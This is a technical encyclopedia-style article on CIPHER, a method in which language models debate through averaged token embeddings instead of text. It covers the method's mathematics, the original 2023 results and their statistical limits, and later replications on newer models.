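# CIPHER: debate between language models through embeddings instead of words

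## From written debate to averaged embeddings (2023)

CIPHER is a method that lets several language models debate a question by exchanging vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of words. A program turns one model's last message back into text only at the end. The name stands for Communicative Inter-Model Protocol Through Embedding Representation. Despite the name, the messages are not encrypted or designed to hide anything. Pham, Liu and colleagues introduced the method in *Let Models Speak Ciphers* in October 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They wanted messages that carry more information than words do, and they reported accuracy 0.5 to 5 percentage points higher than with debate in ordinary language.

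### Tokens, embeddings and temperature

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Meta's LLaMA models, which Pham and colleagues used for most of their experiments, split numbers into single digits, so "66" is two tokens.

At the model's input, a table gives each token its own vector, the token embedding. From there on the network works with vectors only. At its output it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

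$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature gives nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring token, while a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens by probability.

The model writes text one token at a time. It can sample each token at random according to the probabilities, or always take the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. It then adds the token to the text, computes new probabilities from the longer text, and repeats until it picks a special token that marks the end.

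### Voting and debating in words

Because sampling is random, one model can answer the same question in several ways. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, made use of this with a method they called self-consistency, also known as majority voting. The model reasons its way to an answer many times independently, and the commonest answer wins:

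$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Google's PaLM-540B model scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. The idea is that sound reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the correct answer can therefore win the vote even if the model reaches it only 30% of the time. But if enough mistakes lead to the same wrong answer, that answer wins, and taking more samples only makes this result more certain.

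In May 2023, Du, Li and colleagues introduced a method that, unlike a vote, lets answers influence one another, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model first answer the question separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers in its prompt, with a request to use them as advice and give an updated answer. This step can repeat for any number of rounds.

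Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and two rounds of debate. One test, which Pham and colleagues later reused, was arithmetic on six random integers in the form a+b\*c+d-e\*f. On a hundred such problems, a single copy got 67.0% right, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On a hundred grade-school math problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. The grade-school result is much less convincing because each figure has an uncertainty of about four points, as large as debate's lead over the vote.

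In some debates, every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on their first answers could not have done. In others, the copies converged on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. Du and colleagues found the models rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. The method uses only the models' text inputs and outputs, so it works on commercial models whose internals users can't access.

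"Debate" also has an older meaning in AI safety. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems take turns making statements and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that systems trained on the game learn to be honest even about questions the judge could not settle alone. Many people miss that this is a proposal for training, according to *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*. Theorists are still studying the game, and *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) analyses it for superintelligent players.

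In the debates of Du and colleagues and in those of CIPHER, the copies pool their work without a judge or a winner, and the models' weights don't change. Because no human judge has to follow the statements, they only have to be usable by the other copies, which makes CIPHER's approach possible.

Pham and colleagues were also motivated by the view, common in 2023, that discussion and feedback helped mainly the strongest models, such as GPT-4, and did little for smaller open ones. The evidence for this was weaker than it sounded, and much of it did not concern debate. They cited an early version of a study of self-repair, in which a model debugs its own code. The later version, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023), took the extra attempts into account and found that the gains were often modest, varied a lot between groups of problems and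 were sometimes absent. With self-repair, GPT-4 did up to 8% better than with the same number of fresh attempts on one benchmark, but Code Llama, an open model with 13 billion parameters, did up to 10% better on another, so the gains did not divide cleanly between GPT-4 and other models.

Pham and colleagues noted that earlier work on debate had covered only large closed models and had not tested smaller ones.

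On self-repair the old view has since aged badly. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, reported gains for all seven newer models tested, including one with only 8 billion parameters. (The scoring helps here: a problem counts as solved once any attempt passes, so further attempts cannot lower the score.)

### What a written token leaves out

Pham and colleagues argue that sampling loses information. At every position, the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and they call these probabilities its "belief" about what should come next. The model then passes on only one token, so the receiving model gets no information about the others.

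The CIPHER paper gives the example of 6+15\*4+13-0\*27, which equals 79. In a debate in words between two copies of LLaMA2-70B, one copy correctly turned 15\*4 into 60, but then added 6 and 60 and wrote 69, because the most likely token for the second digit was "9" instead of "6". It ended at 82. The other copy wrote 76 for the same step and ended at 89. In the next round, both answered 82.

The authors object that the correct "6" was among the probabilities but was left out of the written message. A reader of the message sees only "69", as if the model had been sure.

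A single written message can't show how close the choice was, but written methods can partly make up for this loss. The second copy could have redone the addition, and debate in words relies on that kind of checking. Repeated sampling would also have sometimes produced the "6", which is part of why voting works.

### The method step by step

CIPHER removes the choice of a token and otherwise keeps the debate of Du and colleagues much as it was.

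1. The tokenizer and the embedding table turn the question and the instructions into a sequence of embeddings, as they would for any prompt.
2. The model computes its probabilities for the next token with the softmax above, at a temperature $T$ set separately for each debater.
3. The program draws no token. It takes the mean of all the token embeddings in the vocabulary, each weighted by its probability:

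$$\overline{\text{emb}} = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \cdot \text{emb}_i$$

4. This averaged embedding joins the end of the model's own input, in the place where the embedding of a sampled token would have gone. The model computes the next probabilities from there.
5. The message ends when the token embedding closest to the newest vector is that of the end marker, or when the message reaches its maximum length.
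6. For the next round, the program places the messages of all debaters after the prompt, and every debater produces a new message from the longer input. The framing stays in ordinary words, such as "Agent 1's solution" and "Your solution", with the vectors slotted in between.
7. After the last round the program replaces each vector with the token whose embedding lies nearest. This nearest-neighbour readout gives text again, and the final answer comes from the debater with the lowest temperature.

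In step 4, the sender also takes its own averaged embeddings as input, so CIPHER changes how each model reasons as well as what it sends to the others. If a CIPHER debate beats a written one, the gain could come from either change, and that comparison alone isn't enough to determine which.

The procedure is also deterministic, so the same model with the same prompt and temperature always produces the same vectors. Two identical copies at the same temperature would therefore send identical opening messages and have nothing to debate. In debates between copies of one model, the debaters differ only in temperature.

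For practical reasons, CIPHER takes its final answer from the debater with the lower temperature. Two debaters can't settle a disagreement by voting, and answers to open-ended questions can't be tallied. A high-temperature debater's vectors may also turn into gibberish when converted back to text. In the paper's tests, this rule did about as well as the best debater. It also means that only one model has to run in the last round, so a three-round debate between two models takes five messages instead of six.

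### A toy example

Suppose the vocabulary had only the tokens "9" and "6", with two-dimensional embeddings. All the numbers here are invented. Let "9" sit at (5, 0) and "6" at (0, 5), and let the model give "9" a probability of 0.6 and "6" a probability of 0.4 at temperature 1. The averaged embedding is

$$0.6 \cdot (5, 0) + 0.4 \cdot (0, 5) = (3, 2)$$

A debate in words with greedy decoding would pass on (5, 0), the embedding of "9". CIPHER passes on (3, 2), a vector weighted towards "9" that also contains a good deal of "6".

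The nearest-neighbour readout converts the vector (3, 2) back to text by choosing the closest token. The vector is √8 (about 2.83) from "9" and √18 (about 4.24) from "6", so the readout returns only "9". The text again omits the 0.4 weight on "6" that CIPHER was meant to preserve.

Temperature moves the vector along the line between the two tokens:

| Temperature | Weight on "9" | Weight on "6" | Averaged embedding |
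|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | (5.00, 0.00) |
| 0.25 | 0.835 | 0.165 | (4.18, 0.82) |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | (3.00, 2.00) |
| 1.75 | 0.558 | 0.442 | (2.79, 2.21) |
| very high | 0.500 | 0.500 | (2.50, 2.50) |

As $T$ goes to 0, all the weight moves to the most likely token, and the average becomes that token's embedding. CIPHER and debate in words then both reduce to greedy decoding. As $T$ grows very large, the weights become equal, and the message approaches the mean of all the token embeddings, regardless of the question. A useful temperature has to lie between these extremes. With a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, raising the temperature also spreads weight over many irrelevant tokens, which the toy example doesn't show.

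Every vector in the table lies on the straight line between (5, 0) and (0, 5). With three tokens, the averages would fill a triangle. In general, they fill the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest region without dents that contains them all, because the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The authors chose averages because they worried that a model might not be able to interpret vectors from outside the hull.

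Staying inside this region is a sensible precaution, but a weak guarantee. During training, the model received only the corners of the region as input, which are the embeddings of actual tokens. Nearly every point inside is new to it, and experiments are needed to show whether it can use such points. A point inside can also lie close to the wrong token. If the toy vocabulary had an "8" at (3, 3) with near-zero probability, the readout of (3, 2) would be "8".

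In the paper's own example, two copies of LLaMA2-70B debated the same sum through CIPHER, one at temperature 0.25 and the other at 1.75. The copy at 0.25 again began with 69 and reached 82. The opening message from the copy at 1.75, converted back to text, gives 66+13 = 79 and then degenerates into strings of backticks and the word "but". In the next round, the copy at 0.25 answered 79.

The correction therefore appeared in the readout as a plain "66". Traces of "6" mixed into other vectors may have contributed, but the example does not show that they did. Temperature alone cannot explain why the hotter copy's readout had "6" where the cooler one's had "9", because temperature does not change the ranking of the tokens. However, the hotter copy had been feeding itself more evenly mixed vectors up to that point, which can change the ranking. The token nearest to an average is also not always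 the most likely one.

### The analogy with Expected SARSA

For intuition, Pham and colleagues compare their method to an algorithm from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. SARSA estimates the value $Q(s, a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. It moves each estimate towards a target made of the reward $r$ and the discounted value of the next action, which it samples:

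$$r + \gamma \, Q(s', a')$$

Expected SARSA replaces the sampled action with an average over all possible next actions, weighted by the probability $\pi$ of taking each:

$$r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s') \, Q(s', a')$$

Expected SARSA, a reinforcement learning method, averages the values of the possible next actions, whereas SARSA uses the value of one sampled action. Averaging removes the sampling noise and makes learning steadier. In the analogy with CIPHER, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the model's probabilities are the policy. Writing a sampled token corresponds to SARSA, and sending the average embedding corresponds to Expected SARSA.

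CIPHER resembles Expected SARSA only loosely, so the comparison explains where the idea came from better than why it should work. Expected SARSA needs an average value and computes one directly, while CIPHER averages input embeddings and then runs the result through a highly nonlinear network. The network's output for a blend of "9" and "6" need not resemble a blend of its outputs for each. CIPHER also involves no learning.

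### Which models can take part

Any two models that read the same language can debate in words. To run CIPHER, a program also needs the model's full set of next-token probabilities at every step and must be able to place vectors directly at the model's input. Open models allow this, but a service that accepts and returns only text does not. The method needs no training or changes to the weights.

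The debaters must also share a vocabulary. Each model has its own embeddings, so the vector that stands for "9" in one may stand for nothing in particular in another. LLaMA-65B and its successor LLaMA2-70B, for example, use the same tokenizer but have different embedding tables. Pham and colleagues got them to debate by storing both models' embeddings for every token and averaging over the receiver's. When LLaMA-65B sends a message, its own probabilities are the weights for averaging the vectors in LLaMA2-70B's table. In the toy example, the weights would still be 0.6 and 0.4, but the receiver's vectors for "9" and "6" would replace (5, 0) and (0, 5).

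The method works because each entry in one model's embedding table has an exact match in the other's. This fails when the models use different tokenizers. If one keeps a word whole and the other splits it into three pieces, the probability for the whole word has no single matching embedding in the other model. "Let Models Speak Ciphers" names this as a main limitation and leaves it to future work. It adds that growing families of open models share a tokenizer, such as LLaMA, LLaMA2 and Code LLaMA, which eases the problem somewhat.

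## What the original experiments showed (2023 to 2024)

Pham and colleagues tested CIPHER mostly in three-round debates between two copies of the same LLaMA model. CIPHER scored higher than debate in words and majority voting on all five of their benchmarks, but most of its leads were only a handful of questions. The experiments also do not show whether averaged embeddings help because the models exchange them or because each model reasons with them.

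### Models, tests and baselines

Two of the benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and the six-number sums of Du and colleagues, which the paper calls Arithmetic. The other three were High School Math, Formal Logic and Professional Psychology, all from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

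LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-70B took all five tests. Falcon-40B-Instruct, MPT-30B, WizardMath-70B and the chat version of LLaMA2-70B debated only on GSM8K.

The prompts contained instructions to reason step by step and usually included worked examples. From the second round on, the examples showed how to use another debater's solution. In the GSM8K prompt, the other debater was wrong in one example, the debater receiving the prompt was wrong in another, and both were wrong in a third. Each example ended with a correct solution.

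Because a debate takes five responses, the authors took the majority vote over five answers as well. This equalises the number of responses but not the amount of computation, because the model processes much longer inputs in the later rounds of a debate.

The researchers chose the temperatures for each method with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores of earlier settings to pick the next one to try.

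### The main results

The table gives accuracies in percent from the final version of the paper. The last two columns give differences between these accuracies in percentage points, which aren't in the paper.

| Model and test | One answer | Vote over five | Debate in words | CIPHER | Lead over debate | Lead over vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B, GSM8K | 60.0 | 64.3 | 64.8 | 66.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
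| LLaMA2-70B, High School Math | 38.3 | 41.3 | 39.4 | 41.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-70B, Psychology | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA2-70B, Formal Logic | 46.0 | 44.4 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| LLaMA2-70B, Arithmetic | 79.5 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 85.0 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| LLaMA-65B, GSM8K | 50.8 | 52.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA-65B, High School Math | 33.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
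| LLaMA-65B, Psychology | 68.8 | 70.5 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| LLaMA-65B, Formal Logic | 43.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 50.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| LLaMA-65B, Arithmetic | 27.6 | 29.8 | 30.4 | 33.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

CIPHER has the highest score in every row, but its lead over the vote varies widely. The lead is large on Formal Logic and Arithmetic, where voting helped little or did worse than a single answer, and close to zero in two other rows. In the October 2023 preprint, Pham and colleagues reported equal scores for the vote and CIPHER with LLaMA2-70B on both High School Math and Psychology. The vote used only five answers, while Wang and colleagues used 40 in their GSM8K test. A larger vote might have closed some of the remaining gaps.

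On GSM8K, the wider set of models gained 0.5 to 3.5 points over debate in words, and the 0.5 is the lower end of the paper's headline range. The test used 200 questions, so a gain of half a point is one more correct answer. The chart of these results doesn't include a majority-vote baseline, so it doesn't show whether CIPHER did better for Falcon, MPT and WizardMath than asking the model five times and taking the most common answer.

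More rounds and more debaters brought small further gains, both for CIPHER and for debate in words.

### How much could be chance

The paper reports each score with a margin, such as 64.8 ± 2.4 for LLaMA2-70B's debate in words on GSM8K. The margin measures how much the score varied across repeated runs of the same method. CIPHER is deterministic, so its margin is always ±0.0. A different set of questions would still have given a different score, so CIPHER's accuracy is not certain to a tenth of a point.

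The usual formula for this second kind of error uses only the accuracy $p$ and the number of questions $n$. The paper doesn't include the calculation, but for CIPHER's 66.0% on GSM8K it gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.66 \cdot 0.34}{200}} \approx 0.033$$

The standard error is therefore about 3.3 points, nearly three times CIPHER's lead over debate in words.

This comparison is too harsh on CIPHER if both methods answered the same questions. Only questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong can show a difference between them. A paired test uses just these questions and is usually more precise. The CIPHER paper doesn't report one, and its totals aren't enough to run it.

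The totals still limit how strong the evidence for CIPHER can be. Its 1.2-point lead on GSM8K is two or three questions. At best, CIPHER solved three questions that debate in words missed, and missed none that debate in words solved. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win all three by chance one time in four, so even this result could easily be luck. With LLaMA2-70B, CIPHER led by four questions on Formal Logic, and the same best case would happen by chance one time in eight.

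The arithmetic result looks better. CIPHER's 3.9-point lead there is about eight questions. If CIPHER solved ten questions that debate in words missed, and missed two that debate in words solved, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If the counts were 15 and 7, the figure would be about 13%.

The ten rows together are stronger evidence than any one of them. Across all ten, CIPHER gave roughly 42 more correct answers than debate in words, out of about 2,000, a gain of 2 points. If the two methods' errors were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.5 points, and comparing the methods question by question would probably lower it. A small real gain is therefore plausible, though how the authors chose the temperatures could weaken that conclusion.

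LLaMA-65B's CIPHER scores of 52.9 on GSM8K and 70.9 on Psychology are puzzling, because a deterministic method tested on 200 questions can only score in steps of half a point. The paper doesn't explain them.

### Which questions set the temperatures

If researchers try many temperature pairs on a set of questions and report the best score on those same questions, some of that score is luck. Pham and colleagues avoided this for GSM8K, Psychology and Arithmetic by tuning on 200 questions and testing on 200 others. They describe no such split for High School Math and Formal Logic.

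CIPHER's scores on these two sets are consistent with using the full MMLU test sets, which have 270 and 126 questions. On Formal Logic, 52.4% and 50.8% correspond to 66 and 64 correct answers out of 126. Unless the authors tuned on other data that they don't mention, they tuned on the same questions they used for the reported scores.

The preprint, which mentions no separate tuning questions for any benchmark, supports the same conclusion. All eight Formal Logic scores and CIPHER's two High School Math scores are the same in the preprint and the final version. On the three benchmarks that later had separate tuning questions, CIPHER's scores changed, although nearly all the listed temperatures stayed the same. The simplest explanation is that the preprint's questions became the tuning set and the authors then added new ones.

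If so, the change suggests how much tuning had inflated the scores. For LLaMA-65B on GSM8K, CIPHER fell from 58.8% to 52.9%, the vote from 57.8% to 52.7% and debate in words from 55.5% to 51.7%. A harder sample of questions could also have lowered these scores, but the score for a single answer barely moved. CIPHER's lead over debate in words shrank from 3.3 points to 1.2. On Arithmetic, however, its leads grew slightly with both models, so tuning on the test questions didn't always inflate CIPHER's scores more than those of the other methods.

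The results may still be somewhat biased in CIPHER's favour because it is deterministic. A lucky score during tuning repeats exactly when CIPHER is run again, while a sampled method loses part of its luck on a rerun. The largest lead over debate in words, 4.8 points for LLaMA-65B on Formal Logic, and the top of the paper's range of 0.5 to 5 points both come from one of the two datasets for which the paper describes no split.

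### Temperature pairs

When two copies of LLaMA2-70B debated on Arithmetic, the best pair of temperatures was 0.15 and 1.75 for CIPHER, and 0.54 and 1.00 for debate in words. On GSM8K, the best pair was 0.38 and 1.00 for CIPHER, and 0.10 and 0.20 for debate in words.

Pham and colleagues explain the wide gap between the debaters' temperatures by saying that the hotter debater's averaged embeddings give more weight to less likely tokens, which complements what the cooler debater contributes. When models debate in words, a temperature that high tends to produce nonsense, because the model sometimes picks a very unlikely token and has to continue from it.

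The other tests don't fit this explanation as well. For LLaMA2-70B, CIPHER's best pair of temperatures was 0.10 and 0.20 on both Psychology and Formal Logic. At these temperatures, an averaged embedding is usually almost the same as a plain token embedding. In the earlier toy example, the 0.6 and 0.4 weights would become about 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.2, and 0.98 and 0.02 at 0.1. Debate in words used the same pair of temperatures on Formal Logic, so CIPHER's 3.2-point lead there came with very little blending. Either a few near-ties between tokens mattered a great deal, or the lead was mostly luck. CIPHER's best setting with four debaters on GSM8K also had no high-temperature debater, since all four temperatures were between 0.20 and 0.65.

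Poorly chosen temperatures can greatly reduce CIPHER's accuracy. In the paper's maps of accuracy across temperature pairs, the colour scale for Psychology runs from 30 to 70% for CIPHER and from 54 to 72% for debate in words. The maps always use the first debater's answer, even when that debater has the higher temperature, so some of the lowest scores may come from final answers that had turned into gibberish. Still, anyone using CIPHER on a new task would need questions with known answers to tune it on.

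A debater normally receives its partner's solution before its own. Pham and colleagues found that swapping the two had a negligible effect when the debaters' temperatures were similar, but could have a large effect when they were very different.

### Better messages or better reasoning

The main results can't separate the effect of the messages from the effect of reasoning with averaged embeddings. The debates between LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-70B give some indication, because the paper reports both models' accuracy after every round, and in round 1 neither model has received a message from the other.

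| Test and round | LLaMA2-70B, words | LLaMA2-70B, CIPHER | LLaMA-65B, words | LLaMA-65B, CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, round 1 | 73.0 | 73.5 | 32.5 | 35.0 |
| Arithmetic, round 2 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 56.0 | 61.5 |
| Arithmetic, round 3 | 72.0 | 74.5 | 60.5 | 62.5 |
| GSM8K, round 1 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 51.3 | 48.0 |
| GSM8K, round 2 | 58.8 | 64.3 | 57.5 | 60.3 |
| GSM8K, round 3 | 61.8 | 64.8 | 59.0 | 63.3 |

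On Arithmetic, LLaMA-65B scored 2.5 points higher with CIPHER than with natural-language debate in round 1, and 2.0 points higher in round 3. The round 1 lead can't be due to vectors from LLaMA2-70B, because LLaMA-65B hadn't received any yet. It could come from reasoning with averaged embeddings, from the different temperatures of the two methods, or from chance, since 2.5 points is only five questions. For LLaMA2-70B, CIPHER's lead grew from 0.5 points in round 1 to 2.5 in round 3.

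The GSM8K results support exchanging vectors much better. LLaMA-65B began 3.3 points behind its counterpart in the written debate and finished 4.3 points ahead, although its partner was hardly any better at the start. This is probably the paper's best evidence that averaged embeddings carry something useful between models. However, LLaMA-65B also reasoned with averaged embeddings while revising its answer, which could explain some of the gain. These results are also unchanged from the preprint, so they predate the separate tuning questions.

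Two experiments missing from the paper's baselines would separate the effects. In one, the models would reason with averaged embeddings but send each other only the text readout. In the other, they would reason in ordinary text but send the averaged embeddings computed along the way.

Debates between LLaMA2-70B and LLaMA-65B mostly helped LLaMA-65B, the weaker model. On Arithmetic, LLaMA2-70B became less accurate in round 2 with both methods, presumably because its partner was so often wrong, and it finished within about a percentage point of its starting accuracy. Two copies of LLaMA2-70B reached 85.0% with CIPHER in the main results. Pairing LLaMA2-70B with a copy of itself therefore works better than pairing it with LLaMA-65B, although the two experiments may have used different questions.

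The authors also observed that debaters using words stop revising once they agree, whereas CIPHER debaters rarely send identical messages and tend to keep refining them. The preprint's figures only partly support this. Between rounds 2 and 3, CIPHER debaters changed their responses slightly more often than debaters using words on GSM8K, but less often on Arithmetic (13.5% against 20.5% for LLaMA2-70B, and 12.0% against 19.5% for LLaMA-65B).

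### Averaging only where the model is uncertain

To find out where the benefit arises, Pham and colleagues ran a partial version of CIPHER on Arithmetic, with copies of LLaMA2-70B at three temperature pairs. The program sent an averaged embedding only where the model was uncertain about the next token. Everywhere else it used the embedding of the most likely token, as in greedy decoding. They tried two measures of uncertainty:

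$$U_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i \qquad\qquad U_{\text{max}} = 1 - \max_i p_i$$

Both measures are zero when one token has all the probability, and both rise as the probability spreads out. With either measure, partial CIPHER did about as well as the full method. Accuracy dropped sharply when the authors reversed the rule, averaging where the model was confident and taking the most likely token where it was uncertain. They conclude that CIPHER benefits from keeping information when the model is unsure.

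Another possible explanation for the drop in the reversed runs is a loss of diversity between the debaters, rather than a loss of information within each message. Where a model is confident, the average is almost identical to the most likely token's embedding, so the reversed rule comes close to greedy decoding throughout. Two copies of the same model would then produce nearly the same message whatever their temperatures, so exchanging messages would add little.

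If the debaters only lost diversity, they should still be about as accurate as a single answer, which scored 79.5% for this model and test in the main results. The authors call the drops "huge", and a drop far below 79.5% would need another cause. A useful control would have sampled a token at the uncertain positions and used the most likely token elsewhere, which would keep the debaters different from each other without sending any averages.

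The preprint sets the uncertainty thresholds at 0.74 for entropy and 0.9 for the other measure. Taken literally, the second threshold means that the program averaged only where the most likely token had a probability below 10%. An even choice between two tokens scores about 0.69 on entropy (with natural logarithms) and 0.5 on the other measure, so it would meet neither threshold. The program would therefore have sent a near-even choice between "9" and "6", the paper's own example of lost information, as a plain digit.

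If partial CIPHER matched the full method under these thresholds, the benefit on Arithmetic must have come mainly from positions where the probability was spread over many tokens, rather than split almost evenly between two. Most such positions would be in the messages of the debater with the higher temperature. However, the thresholds may be a misprint.

### Expert and nonsense partners

In another experiment on GSM8K, Pham and colleagues had LLaMA2-70B or the much smaller LLaMA2-7B debate a partner of known quality. An "expert" partner always gave the correct answer. One poor partner ran at an extremely high temperature and produced nonsense, while another gave correct answers to the wrong questions.

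Poor partners hurt the 7B model but did the 70B model little harm. This suggests that the larger model can ignore a useless message, which may be why it can debate with a partner at temperature 1.75 whose text readout is partly gibberish. A good result with such a partner therefore isn't enough to show that the debater used the partner's message. In the runs with the expert, the debater didn't fix all its mistakes even when it was given the correct answer, which suggests a limit on how well it can use the messages it receives.

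## How the finding fared in later tests (2025 to 2026)

CIPHER's lead over debate in words mostly disappeared when other researchers ran the method on newer models. Two groups used it in 2025 as a baseline for their own methods, and in each group's main comparison it did worse than written messages two times out of three. The likely reason, based on studies of single models that reason with averaged embeddings, is that a model mostly follows the most probable token in the average and ignores the rest.

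### A rerun of the debates

The closest thing to a replication is *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory*, by Tang, Su and colleagues (2025). Like Pham and colleagues, they ran three-round debates between two copies of a model, but used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and Meta's Llama3.1-8B. They tested the models on 300 questions from GSM8K and three subjects from MMLU.

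The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column, in percentage points, isn't in the paper.

| Model and test | One answer | Debate in words | CIPHER | CIPHER's lead over debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 87.9 | 90.6 | 89.3 | -1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Abstract Algebra | 47.7 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, College Math | 39.0 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Formal Logic | 45.0 | 47.6 | 48.8 | 1.2 |
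| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | 78.7 | 83.3 | 81.7 | -1.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Abstract Algebra | 22.7 | 28.3 | 21.5 | -6.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B, College Math | 21.7 | 22.7 | 19.5 | -3.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Formal Logic | 35.7 | 38.9 | 35.3 | -3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.1 | 93.0 | -0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Abstract Algebra | 56.7 | 71.0 | 65.0 | -6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, College Math | 50.7 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Formal Logic | 56.6 | 60.9 | 56.8 | -4.1 |

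CIPHER won three comparisons, all with Qwen2.5-7B, tied one and lost eight. On average it was 1.8 points behind. Llama scored 21.5% on Abstract Algebra, below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of its responses probably contained no usable answer.

Tang and colleagues ran CIPHER differently from its inventors, Pham and colleagues. One debater used the model's default temperature (0.7 for Qwen and 0.6 for Llama), and the other used half of it. Pham and colleagues had tuned both temperatures, which matter a lot for CIPHER's accuracy. Tang and colleagues also averaged the accuracy of both debaters' final answers, whereas CIPHER normally takes the answer of the debater with the lower temperature. Their prompts contained no worked examples of how to use a partner's solution. Their result therefore applies to CIPHER without tuning, which is how most people would first try it.

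Something other than the averaging also seems to have affected the scores. In another set of tasks, two agents held different documents and had to question each other to find an answer. Tang and colleagues set CIPHER's temperature to 0 and used greedy decoding for the written messages. At that temperature CIPHER is greedy decoding too, so the two methods should have given the same results. Yet on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.3% with written messages and 37.3% with CIPHER, a gap as large as CIPHER's worst loss in the debates. The two programs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how they formatted the messages.

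The paper also gives two different scores for Llama's written debate on College Math, 22.7% in the main results and 24.5% in a later comparison. The rerun is therefore decent evidence that CIPHER has no reliable advantage on these models, but much weaker evidence that it hurts performance.

The Formal Logic results fit the suspicion that the debaters' messages contained little new information. Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.81% with CIPHER after two, three, four and five rounds, while debate in words moved between 45.2% and 47.6%. The CIPHER debaters had apparently stopped changing their answers after round two, although Pham and colleagues had described them as the ones that keep refining. Both temperatures were fairly low, so the two copies probably produced nearly the same messages. Their answers differed on at least one question, because 123 of the 252 final answers were correct and identical answers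 would have given an even number. Adding a third, fourth or fifth debater lowered CIPHER's score to between 43% and 44%.

### A rerun with divided information

*KVComm* (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025) used a task further from ordinary debate, in which one model read a document and another received a question about it. The first model didn't know the question, so it had to summarise whatever seemed important in at most 256 tokens. This task measures how well a message conveys facts, rather than whether two models can correct each other's reasoning.

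In the main results, covering three pairs of models and eight datasets, CIPHER beat written messages in 6 of 24 comparisons, tied in 2 and lost in 16. The results varied widely between pairs. On a task of choosing which company to invest in, scored from 0 to 1, two variants of the Falcon3-7B model scored 0.80 with words and 0.19 with CIPHER. In the paper's additional results, a pair of Llama-3.1-8B variants scored 0.39 with words and 0.71 with CIPHER on the same task, and CIPHER won on six of the eight datasets. With two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods' scores never differed by more than 0.05.

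Shi and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, and they don't mention tuning CIPHER's temperatures. Still, if CIPHER had a real and general advantage over words, its results should not swing this much in both directions.

### Models mostly follow the likeliest token

Since 2025, researchers have used the name "soft thinking" for the part of CIPHER in which a model feeds averaged embeddings back to itself, and have studied it without the messages between models. In *Soft Thinking* (2025), a single model reasons this way and then writes its final answer in ordinary tokens. Researchers hoped the average would let the model pursue several lines of reasoning at once.

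*SofT-GRPO* (2025) contains a mathematical version of this argument. To consider every possible next token properly, one would run the network $f$ on each token's embedding and average the results. Soft thinking averages first and runs the network once:

$$f\Big(\sum_i p_i \cdot \text{emb}_i\Big) \approx \sum_i p_i \cdot f(\text{emb}_i)$$

Because the network is nonlinear, only experiments can show whether the approximation is any good.

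Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, compared soft thinking with ordinary sampled text on three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Soft thinking did worse with all three. Its average scores over eight benchmarks in math, science and programming were 72.1%, 80.1% and 79.2%, against 78.5%, 82.4% and 83.0% for sampled text.

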